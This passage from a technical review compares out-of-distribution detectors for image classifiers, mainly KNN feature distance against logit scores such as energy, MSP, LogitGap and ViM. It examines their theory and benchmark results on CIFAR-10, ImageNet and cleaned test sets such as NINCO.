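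Sun and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their detector needs no OOD data. Some other methods train the network on a sample of outliers, and their results may depend on that sample. MSP and the basic energy score need no OOD data either, so KNN has no advantage over them in this respect.

### The algorithm

The detector stores the reference set (50,000 normalised vectors of 512 numbers for the CIFAR-10 network) and measures the distance *r*ₖ from a new input's vector to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the set. It accepts the input as ID if −*r*ₖ ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold that 95% of ID examples reach.

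The threshold should be based on held-out examples. A training example is already in the reference set, so its nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. The network has also usually fitted it more closely than new data. A threshold based on training examples would therefore reject too many ID inputs.

The search does not use class labels, so the *k* neighbours may belong to several classes. It does not use the network's final layer either, so the detector can flag an input regardless of which class the network predicts.

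Nearest-neighbour search can be fast even with over a million stored vectors. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a software library for fast similarity search, and their ImageNet detector took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the network's own computation. The energy score took 7.0 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 35.8.

An alternative score averages the distances to all *k* neighbours instead of using only the *k*-th. Sun and colleagues found that this performed about equally well, and they kept the *k*-th distance because it fits their theory better. *Catalyst* (2026) and *DAVIS* (2026) both describe their "KNN" baseline as the average version, and neither description includes a normalisation step. Results labelled KNN may therefore come from different scores. Averaging makes little difference, but normalisation can determine whether the detector works.

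### Why the features are normalised

Sun and colleagues tested their detector with and without normalisation on an ImageNet network. Normalisation lowered the mean FPR95 by 61 percentage points to 38.5%, so the mean without normalisation must have been about 99.5%. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%. The raw distances did worse than that because they placed OOD images closer to the training data than many ID images were.

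This happened because ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images. Suppose an ID image and its stored neighbour both have feature vectors of length 10, at an angle of 50 degrees. The distance between them is 8.5. An OOD image has a vector of length 6, at an angle of 55 degrees to the same neighbour. Its angle is larger, but its distance is only 8.2, so it looks more familiar than the ID image. Normalising the vectors to length 1 changes the distances to 0.85 for the ID image and 0.92 for the OOD image, so the OOD image is correctly placed further from the neighbour.

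*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) offers a reason why familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors. The network computes each logit as a product of the features and a class's weights, so training can increase confidence in correct answers by lengthening the features. Unfamiliar images activate the learned filters less, so their vectors are usually shorter. However, *Mahalanobis++* shows that in some pretrained networks, OOD images can have longer feature vectors than ID images.

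*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates density by fitting a flexible probability model to the features instead of counting neighbours, and normalising the features also substantially improved detection on far-OOD data with this method. According to the paper, longer feature vectors go with larger logits and higher class probabilities, so the energy score can benefit from the length that normalisation discards.

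### From distance to density

The theoretical argument for KNN distance is that it measures how densely the training data fill the space around an input. Suppose the reference set contains *n* normalised vectors with *m* entries each. They lie on a spherical surface with *m* − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe has two.

Now draw a patch on the surface around a new input *z*, just large enough to reach its *k*-th neighbour. The patch contains *k* of the *n* stored vectors, a share of *k*/*n*. Its area is roughly a constant *c* times its radius to the power *m* − 1. Dividing the share by the area gives an estimate of the ID density at *z*:

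$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

Only *r*ₖ differs between inputs, so ranking them by KNN distance is the same as ranking them by estimated density. The density values themselves are less informative because, with 512 features, a 1% increase in the distance divides the estimated density by about 160.

How close the estimate comes to the true density depends on *k*. If *k* is small, a few stray training examples can change the result. If *k* is large, the patch may extend over regions with very different densities. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, proved that for data in *d* dimensions the total error is at most a constant times

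$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The proof covers densities that are smooth and nowhere close to zero within a bounded region. Both terms go to zero if *k* grows and *n* grows faster, so the estimate becomes exact with unlimited data.

For real feature vectors, this would take more data than anyone could collect. For the CIFAR-10 network, *k* is 50, *n* is 50,000 and *d* is 511, so the first term is 0.987. Halving it by adding training data would require multiplying the 50,000 images by a number with 154 digits. The bound therefore gives no assurance at practical dataset sizes. Zhao and Lai also show that no other density estimator can improve much on neighbour counting in the worst case.

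Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) take the problem seriously in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, although two of them also worked on the original KNN paper. They consider 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length one. A smaller cube containing ten of them needs sides of about 0.996, so the "neighbourhood" spans almost the full range of every dimension.

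Trained features, however, form clusters and probably vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, which would explain why KNN works as well as it does. But irrelevant features may still make the distances less informative. Ghosal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, so that each class's logit depended on only a subset of the features. The mean FPR95 of KNN was 31.3% on this network, compared with 47.2% on an ordinarily trained one. Energy had 57.1% on the ordinary network, so KNN was ahead even without the change.

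### What Theorem 6.1 proves

A density estimate becomes a decision only with some idea of where OOD inputs fall. Sun and colleagues assume that a share ε of all test inputs is OOD. They further assume that these inputs never fall where the ID density is high, and that they spread evenly over the rest of the sphere:

$$p_{\text{out}}(z) = \begin{cases} c_0 & \text{if } p_{\text{in}}(z) < c_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

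They choose this model because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will look like. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input is ID:

$$P(\text{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

An ideal detector that knew both densities would accept an input if this probability were at least some chosen value β. Theorem 6.1 concerns a detector that has to estimate them. It takes the ID density from the neighbour distances, and puts the edge of the dense region where the estimated ID density equals

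$$t = \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat{c}_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

with ĉ₀ as the estimated OOD density outside the dense region. The theorem states that this detector makes the same decision on every input as a KNN detector with the threshold

$$\lambda = -\left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c\,n\,\hat{c}_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

The proof has two cases. Inside the dense region, the estimated OOD density is zero, so the estimated probability of ID is one and the detector accepts the input. Outside it, the estimated ID density is below *t*, so the probability is below β and the detector rejects the input. The edge of the region lies at a single estimated density and therefore at a single distance, −λ. For example, if 10% of inputs are OOD and β is 0.5, the detector accepts an input when its estimated ID density is at least ĉ₀/9.

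This shows what the KNN threshold does, but the two detectors agree by construction. Both put a cut-off on the same density estimate, and the edge of the dense region was chosen to match. If the estimate is poor, they make the same mistakes. An operator also can't use the formula to set λ without knowing the share of OOD inputs.

The assumption about OOD data matters more, because real OOD datasets don't spread evenly over a sphere. A set of house numbers or hotel reviews tends to occupy a few regions of the feature space, and some of these may lie inside the dense ID region. Distances fail in that case, which the theorem excludes by assumption. For example, KNN accepted 85.7% of the headlines that Baran and colleagues made from shuffled words. Whether OOD inputs land in the dense region depends on how the network was trained, but the theorem treats the network's features as fixed.

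The theorem also doesn't compare KNN with energy, and it has no bearing on stability, because a detector could do well on average over evenly spread inputs and still vary greatly from one real dataset to the next. Sun and colleagues present the theorem as a complement to their experiments, and stability has to be judged from the experiments.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, with the ordinary classification loss. It classified 94.2% of test images correctly. They then applied all the scores in the table below to this network. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

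| OOD data | KNN | Energy | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.0 | 54.4 | 9.2 | 59.7 |
| LSUN | 18.5 | 10.2 | 67.7 | 45.2 |
| iSUN | 24.7 | 27.5 | 6.0 | 54.6 |
| Textures | 26.7 | 55.2 | 23.2 | 66.5 |
| Places365 | 47.8 | 42.8 | 83.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean | 29.15 | 38.02 | 37.94 | 57.67 |

This is good evidence that KNN performs well overall and varies less between datasets than energy or the Mahalanobis distance. It has the best mean by almost nine points, although it doesn't come first on any of the five datasets. Its FPR95 ranges from 18.5% to 47.8%, compared with 10.2% to 55.2% for energy and 6.0% to 83.5% for Mahalanobis. Someone who had tested the Mahalanobis distance only on SVHN and iSUN would not have expected it to do so badly on Places365.

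The comparison between KNN and Mahalanobis also shows that using features doesn't alone make a score stable. Both scores use the same features of the same network, but the Mahalanobis distance is by far the least stable of the four.

KNN's lead over energy in mean FPR95 comes almost entirely from SVHN and Textures, where its FPR95 is 26 and 28 points lower. On iSUN the two are within three points, and on LSUN and Places365 energy is better by eight and five points. KNN also has the higher mean AUROC, 94.6% against 93.1%, but energy is ahead on three of the five datasets, though on iSUN by less than a tenth of a point. KNN's worst-case advantage on CIFAR-10 is mostly in FPR95, since the lowest AUROCs are nearly equal, 89.9% for KNN on Places365 and 89.4% for energy on Textures.

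Sun and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary across training runs, so the smaller gaps could easily change with another random seed. The gaps on SVHN and Textures are large enough that they would probably remain.

### Results on ImageNet

The same paper's ImageNet results support the opposite conclusion. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, again with the ordinary loss, and it classified 75.1% of test images correctly. The SUN dataset, like Places, is a collection of scenes.

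| OOD data | KNN FPR95 | Energy FPR95 | KNN AUROC | Energy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.8 | 55.7 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| SUN | 68.9 | 59.3 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Places | 78.2 | 64.9 | 74.1 | 82.9 |
| Textures | 10.9 | 53.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |
| Mean | 54.4 | 58.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

(Sun and colleagues print KNN's mean FPR95 as 54.68, but the four values average 54.43.)

KNN has the better mean FPR95 and energy has the better mean AUROC, so the averages don't show which is the better detector. But energy is clearly the more stable score on this network. Its FPR95 varies by only 11 points between datasets, compared with 67 for KNN, and its worst FPR95 is 64.9%, compared with 78.2%. Energy's AUROC also varies less and has the better worst case.

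KNN has a better mean FPR95 than energy only because of Textures. Without that dataset, energy does better, averaging 60.0% to KNN's 68.9%. Wang and colleagues found the largest residuals on Textures, so it is unusually favourable to feature-based scores. They warn that a test set with one central theme can be easy to "hack", because a method that happens to suit the theme gains a lot.

Some of the test images are also wrongly labelled as OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD datasets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the images with such objects and none of the others would still have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places. The values of 78.2% and 64.9% therefore make both scores look worse on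 Places than they are.

This contamination makes KNN's success on Textures less impressive. If a quarter of the images contain ImageNet objects and KNN accepts only 10.9% of all images, it must reject more than half of the images that contain those objects. KNN seems to respond to close-up patterns at least as much as to the absence of familiar classes. That is useful if the aim is to flag any unusual image, but not if the system should still recognise a zebra from a close-up of its stripes.

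Contamination can't explain all of the energy score's advantage on the other datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in only 2.5% of the iNaturalist images, and the energy score still does better on that dataset, by four points in both FPR95 and AUROC.

### Training the network for distances

Sun and colleagues write that using KNN distance with the features of a standard classifier "is not performant", and that it needs a compact feature space, in which images of the same class lie close together. Ordinary training only requires the correct class to have the largest logit by a good margin, so images of the same class can still differ widely in directions that the final layer discards.

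Their answer is supervised contrastive training, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, developed to improve classification. In each training step, the method makes two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network computes features for each copy, and a small extra network compresses them into a vector *z* of length one, usually with 128 entries. For each copy *i*, the other copies of the same class, *P*(*i*), are its positives. All copies of other classes are its negatives. The loss is

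$$L = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The product *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The fraction works like a softmax over all the other copies in the batch and is large when *i* is closer to the positive *p* than to most of the rest. Minimising the loss therefore pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

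The constant τ, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. At that value, a positive with a similarity of 0.9 counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much in the denominator as a negative with a similarity of 0.5.

After this training, Khosla and colleagues discard the small extra network, freeze the rest, and train a linear layer on the frozen features to produce the logits. The features are therefore learned by comparing angles between images, which KNN distance also measures, and the final layer does not influence them.

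The results improve a great deal. On CIFAR-10, KNN's mean FPR95 falls from 29.2% to 11.1%, and its worst value, again on Places365, from 47.8% to 23.0%. On ImageNet, the changes are as follows:

| OOD data | KNN FPR95, ordinary training | KNN FPR95, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| SUN | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Places | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| Textures | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| Mean | 54.4 | 38.5 |

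KNN also becomes steadier, but its range of 44 points is still about four times energy's range on the ordinary network. Its worst case is now somewhat better than energy's worst case of 64.9%.

Sun and colleagues report that KNN with contrastive training beats the best baseline on ImageNet by 18 points of FPR95. But that baseline, ODIN (the refinement of MSP), uses the ordinary network, so the 18 points combine the effects of a new score and a new network. The contrastive ImageNet network also classifies better, with an accuracy of 79.1% instead of 75.1%, and the contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs instead of 100.

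Their only fair comparison on the contrastive ImageNet network is with the Mahalanobis distance, which has a mean FPR95 of 63.2%. KNN also beats it on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, by 11.1% to 16.5%, and on four harder OOD datasets, by six to sixteen points. This is solid evidence that nearest-neighbour distances work better than the Gaussian model in the form they tested. Their tables don't include results for energy or MSP on the contrastive networks, so we can't tell whether a logit-based score would have improved just as much.

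*Mahalanobis++* fills part of this gap, since its 44 models include a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training. On this network, KNN has a mean FPR95 of 47.0% over five OOD datasets and energy has 47.3%. Energy is clearly better on one of the five, with 57.0% against 65.8% on NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked image by image for ImageNet objects. On a ResNet-50 without contrastive training in the same comparison, the means are 67.8% for KNN and 95.9% for energy. The two networks probably differ in more than the loss, but energy improves more than KNN on the contrastively trained one. Contrastive training may well produce better features for detecting unfamiliar images, and logits from a new final layer trained on those features seem to keep much of the benefit.

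## The case for logit scores

Features contain information that the logits lack, but using more information doesn't necessarily make a detector more stable. A logit score doesn't depend on stored examples, which can be too few or badly chosen, and it is computed from the same logits that determine the classifier's prediction. There is fairly good evidence that logit scores are stable and need little computation. However, MSP has some of these advantages and energy has others, and no single score has them all.

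### What a logit score needs

MSP and energy use only numbers the classifier already computes. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) measured the time and storage that several detectors add to an ImageNet network. MSP and energy took less than a microsecond per image and stored nothing. KNN took 340 microseconds and stored 105 megabytes, even with only about 1% of the training images in its reference set.

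The extra time rarely matters, since Sun and colleagues needed 7 milliseconds per image for the network and the energy score alone. The reference set is the bigger obstacle. A company that buys a trained classifier without its training data can use MSP, but it would have to collect its own ID examples to use KNN. Retraining the network changes the features, so the company must then recompute and store all the reference vectors.

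Logit scores also have fewer settings to get wrong. MSP and the basic form of energy need only a threshold, while KNN also requires choosing *k*, the reference examples and whether to normalise the features.

### Evidence in the length of the features

Logit scores depend on the length of the feature vector, which the normalised KNN distance discards. If the bias is zero, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every logit. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) become (4, 0, 0), which raises MSP from 0.79 to 0.96 and energy from 2.2 to 4.0, while the KNN distance stays the same.

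This sensitivity helps only if familiar inputs do get larger logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the average logits of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Images | Largest logit | Mean of the other nine | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 0.79 |
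| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| SVHN | 5.51 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

The largest logit is clearly higher for familiar images, as Liu and colleagues argued when they proposed the energy score. But on this network the mean of all ten logits, which softmax discards, is lower for familiar images, which works against detection. Energy still works because it closely follows the largest logit. MSP also benefits from the other nine logits being lower for familiar images. In Liang and colleagues' tests with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 on six OOD datasets, MSP had a mean FPR95 of 37.2% and energy had 48.3%, although their AUROCs were almost equal (89.8% and 90.0%).

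### Whether the prediction can be trusted

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a run-time monitor should reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong and accept all others. On this view, OOD detection is only a proxy for finding errors, and sending a correctly labelled text to a human wastes time, even if the text is unfamiliar.

MSP fits this aim well. If the class probabilities are accurate, MSP is the probability that the prediction is correct, so rejecting the inputs with the lowest MSP removes the most errors for a given number of rejections. KNN distance has no such link to errors. An input close to training examples from two classes has a small KNN distance even if both classes are equally likely.

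The energy score doesn't have this link either. Suppose a two-class model gives one input the logits (10, 10) and another (10, 0). The first prediction is a guess, with an MSP of 0.5, and the second has an MSP of 0.99995. Yet the first has the higher energy score, 10.7 compared with 10.0.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, note that earlier studies agreed that no modern OOD detector does better than MSP at detecting errors. They tested nine detectors, including energy and KNN, on 13 network architectures and concluded that the newer detectors had improved on older benchmarks mainly by giving higher scores to ID images that the network misclassifies. A benchmark for new classes counts accepting such an image as a success because its class is known, but an operator who wants to catch errors would count it as a failure. Whether a detector looks better than MSP can therefore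 depend on whether the aim is to detect new classes or to catch errors.

In their example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's prediction, but it substantially lowered the image's rank under ViM and ReAct, two of the newer detectors. An operator who cares only about correct labels would have no reason to reject the zoomed image if the prediction was right.

### Five networks and sixteen scores

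The main experiment of Yang, Kim and Bahk gives the most direct support for the stability of logit scores. In five settings, they compared 16 existing scores with their own, which combines energy with a score from the features. Two of the settings use convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18 and WideResNet), and three use networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B). Each network was tested on eight OOD datasets, which makes 40 pairs of ID and OOD data. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight datasets, in per cent.

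| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 74.4–85.0 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 77.2–84.0 |
| KNN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 44.8–83.6 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 80.9–89.3 |

Energy varies by 7 points between settings, MSP by 11 and KNN by 39. But the three ImageNet runs stored only about 1% of the training images, which makes KNN much less accurate. With all the images stored, KNN's lowest average would be 77.8%, slightly above energy's. The table therefore shows that KNN can do very badly when its reference set is small, a risk logit scores don't have, but not that energy is steadier across networks than KNN with a full reference set.

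The two CIFAR-100 networks allow a fairer comparison, because KNN had the full training set there. KNN has the higher average on both, by 1.2 and 3.6 points. On the WideResNet, however, energy is steadier and its worst result is better. Its AUROC stays between 74.6% and 78.7% on all eight OOD datasets, while KNN's ranges from 70.3% on handwritten digits to 90.7% on house numbers.

This steadiness is less useful at a fixed threshold. Energy's FPR95 on the WideResNet lies between 78% and 87%, so it accepts most of the unfamiliar images from every dataset. KNN's FPR95 ranges from 46% to 87%, so it is no higher than energy's at its worst and far lower at its best. Baran and colleagues' text classifiers showed a similar pattern under background shift, where energy performed poorly on all six pairs.

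The table also gives good evidence against the claim that feature distances are unstable. The Mahalanobis distance on normalised features beats energy in all five settings, and its lowest average (80.9%) is well above energy's lowest. It used the same 1% of ImageNet images as KNN. So a feature distance can be both stable across networks and better than energy.

This advantage is less clear for individual OOD datasets. On the ResNet-50, the AUROC of the normalised Mahalanobis distance ranges from 59.0% to 98.6%, while that of energy ranges from 70.3% to 91.3%. Energy has the higher minimum AUROC in four of the five settings, by 11.3 points on the ResNet-50 and by at most 1.5 points in the other three. An operator using the ResNet-50 who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive could still reasonably prefer energy.

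Some methods that end in a logit score are unstable. ASH, for example, removes small activations from the features before computing the logits. Its AUROC on the ResNet-50 is 83.7%, higher than plain energy's, but falls to 36.8% on the ViT, where it usually scores an OOD image as more familiar than an ID image.

In *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), the KNN detector searched the features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images instead of a small reference set. Across four networks, average AUROC ranged from 80.5% to 90.3% for KNN, 79.8% to 87.1% for MSP, and 70.7% to 92.1% for energy. Energy varied the most, and its lowest value was on a ViT-B/16, the architecture on which KNN collapsed in the CORE comparison.

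But in the same results, a logit-based score called GEN beats KNN on all four networks by 1.4 to 4.5 points, with an AUROC of 83.3% to 92.8%. GEN measures how widely the probability spreads over the most likely classes. It is probably the best current evidence that a score can match or beat KNN without stored examples. GEN uses only the class probabilities, so its success doesn't depend on the overall logit level, which the energy score was designed to keep.

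### MSP on cleaned ImageNet data

The argument for MSP gained support in 2023, when Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the contaminated ImageNet test sets with NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a dataset of 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. They inspected each image and removed it if it showed, or might have shown, any part of an object from the thousand ImageNet classes.

Contamination especially penalises good classifiers. In one image from the older test sets, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges. Orange is an ImageNet class, and a strong transformer recognised the fruit with high confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as a missed OOD input. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly rejected.

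On the cleaned data, many detectors failed to improve consistently on MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 classifiers and averaged FPR95 over the 64 classes. KNN and energy each had a higher FPR95 than MSP on 15 of the 26. MSP's highest FPR95 was 78.8%, compared with 86.9% for KNN and 89.1% for energy. Energy's results depended heavily on how the network had been trained. It beat MSP on eight of the nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection, but on only one of the twelve without extra pre-training.

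They also tried simple synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey ones, which a camera might produce when it fails or something covers the lens. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. MSP accepted none of these, although it accepted 60.5% of another kind of synthetic image. An average over natural photographs would not show these failures.

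Features were still useful in these results. On 25 of the 26 networks, the detector with the lowest FPR95 on NINCO used them. Two feature-based scores, a modified Mahalanobis distance and one based on the angle between an image's features and the class means, improved on MSP fairly consistently. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on one pre-trained transformer but often did badly on other networks.

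In *Mahalanobis++*, a later paper, the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features had the best average of all the detectors tested, so a general claim that feature distances can't reliably beat MSP is out of date.

The size of the improvement depends on the test images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky selected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, so that the OOD and ID images came from the same collection process. The newer detectors they tested improved very little on MSP on these images. Their study came before the normalised Mahalanobis results on 44 ImageNet models, so it doesn't show how well that score would do on the same images.

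### LogitGap, a recent attempt at a better logit score

Liang and colleagues tried to get more out of the logits by using the pattern in the table of averages above, where familiar images have a higher largest logit and lower other logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the average distance from the largest logit to the next ones. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, and only the top *N* included, it is

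$$\mathrm{LogitGap}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\bigl(f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(j)}(x)\bigr)$$

MSP depends mostly on the closest competitors of the predicted class, while LogitGap gives all *N* − 1 gaps equal weight. For example, a photograph of a dog might get the logits (10, 9, 0, 0, 0) because it resembles two similar breeds, while another image gets (10, 5, 5, 5, 5). MSP is 0.73 for the dog and 0.97 for the other image, so it ranks the dog as less familiar. LogitGap is 7.75 for the dog and 5 for the other image, which reverses the order. LogitGap's order is sensible for detecting new classes, but it makes the score a weaker guide to whether a prediction can be trusted, since the network may well have predicted the wrong breed.

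Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither the softmax probabilities nor LogitGap, so Liang and colleagues are only partly right to present LogitGap as a way to keep the information about logit size that softmax loses. In their example, two inputs with the logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50) both get an MSP of 0.70 and a LogitGap of 1.54. Energy separates them, at 0.92 and 1.33.

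LogitGap has an extra setting, *N*, which is the number of logits to include. With many classes, the smallest logits are similar for familiar and unfamiliar images and mostly add noise. The simple version uses the top 20% of the logits, or the top half when there are only 10 or 20 classes. An adaptive version takes 100 ID examples and imitates OOD data by mixing the features of pairs of them and, in most cases, adding noise. It then picks the *N* that best separates the real examples from the artificial ones. For ImageNet, it chose 88 logits, compared with 200 in the simple version. It no longer needs the examples once it has chosen *N*.

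According to a theorem in the paper, LogitGap's FPR is no higher than MSP's if the softmax divides the logits by a temperature above 2(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of classes. For ImageNet, the temperature must exceed 1,998, while ordinary MSP uses 1. At such high temperatures, the largest probability is almost exactly a constant plus a multiple of the average gap, so the two scores rank inputs almost identically. The last step of the proof also requires a higher temperature than the one in the theorem. The evidence for LogitGap therefore has to come from the experiments.

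Those show small to moderate gains:

| Classifier | LogitGap AUROC | MSP AUROC | LogitGap FPR95 | MSP FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet classes | 79.2 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 78.6 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.65 | 84.62 | 47.6 | 49.1 |

LogitGap's gains are largest on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. But LogitGap still accepts three quarters of the OOD images there. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it improves the average slightly, but the AUROCs are practically equal and its worst FPR95 on any of the five OOD datasets is slightly higher than MSP's (75.5% against 73.6%). None of these comparisons includes KNN.

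How well LogitGap works on text is unknown, because Liang and colleagues tested it only on images and one set of sound recordings. For a classifier with two classes, though, there is only one gap, and MSP rises whenever that gap does, so LogitGap and MSP rank all inputs in the same order. On Baran and colleagues' two-class sentiment tasks, LogitGap would therefore have the same AUROCs as MSP, which were well below KNN's on average.

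### Confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs

The main weakness of logit scores is that a network can be confident about an input from a class it has never seen. If an unfamiliar animal looks much more like a sea lion than like any other known class, the network gives "sea lion" nearly all the probability, even if the animal looks little like the sea lions in the training data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs an example in which outliers tend to get a higher maximum probability and a higher maximum logit than ID inputs. The paper adds that the margin between the two highest probabilities can fail for the same reason, so changing the formula for confidence doesn't solve the problem in general.

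The ImageNet-O test set has many images of this kind. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its makers chose images from outside the ImageNet classes to which a ResNet-50 had given high confidence. On this test set, the ResNet-50 of Yang, Kim and Bahk reached an AUROC of 69.8% with MSP and 75.0% with energy. It reached 89.1% with KNN, despite the small reference set, and 95.3% with the normalised Mahalanobis distance. The logits had evidently lost much of the strong evidence in the features that these images were unusual.

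The test is biased against logit scores because its makers selected images for the mistake that logit scores make. About a fifth of the images also contain objects from known classes. But the scores rank in the same order on the transformers, which differ more from the network used in the selection. On the ViT, energy reached 78.9% and the normalised Mahalanobis distance 85.5%; on the Swin network, they reached 82.8% and 93.3%. The gap is smaller on both than on the ResNet-50, so the selection probably explains only part of the gap.

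Feature-based scores, however, don't catch every confident mistake. One of the 64 classes in NINCO is the Galápagos fur seal, which classifiers often mistake for a sea lion. With the transformer that gave the best overall results on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance classified 98% of the fur seals as in-distribution. It also classified 84% of the doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels, as in-distribution.

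## The case that neither score is enough alone

Energy misses unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies confidently, and KNN distance misses those whose features point the same way as stored training features. Some researchers therefore combine the two kinds of score, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds measure the wrong thing, so combining them can't solve the problem. Combined scores do improve detection, but mostly on OOD data that differ clearly from the training data. The paper's objection is strongest for unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones, although part of its evidence concerns the Mahalanobis distance and may not hold for KNN.

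### ViM: a logit for "none of the classes"

ViM, which Wang and colleagues proposed, adds an imaginary class to the classifier and gives it a high logit when an input's features look unusual. It first moves the origin of the feature space to remove the bias term from the logits. It then computes the Residual score, which is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

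Residuals and logits have different scales, so ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, the average largest logit of the training examples divided by their average residual. The result is the logit of the imaginary class, and softmax gives that class a probability:

$$p_0(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{Residual}(x)}}{e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{Residual}(x)} + \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A high probability means that the input is probably OOD. Dividing the probability of all the real classes together by *p*₀ and taking the logarithm gives an equivalent score, with higher values for more familiar inputs:

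$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \mathrm{Energy}(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Residual}(x)$$

So ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features. ViM beat both its components on all four OOD datasets when tested on BiT, the large ImageNet classifier on which Wang and colleagues had tested Residual. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that people checked one by one. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

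| OOD data | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Textures | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| iNaturalist | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Mean | 78.5 | 84.1 | 90.9 |

This is good evidence that the two components miss different images. ViM's worst result is 83.9%, compared with 63.6% for energy and 76.8% for Residual, and its results vary less. But the gain depends on the network. On a vision transformer that already reached 94.9% with energy, ViM reached 96.2%. ViM also did much worse than energy on long film reviews in the benchmark by Baran and colleagues.

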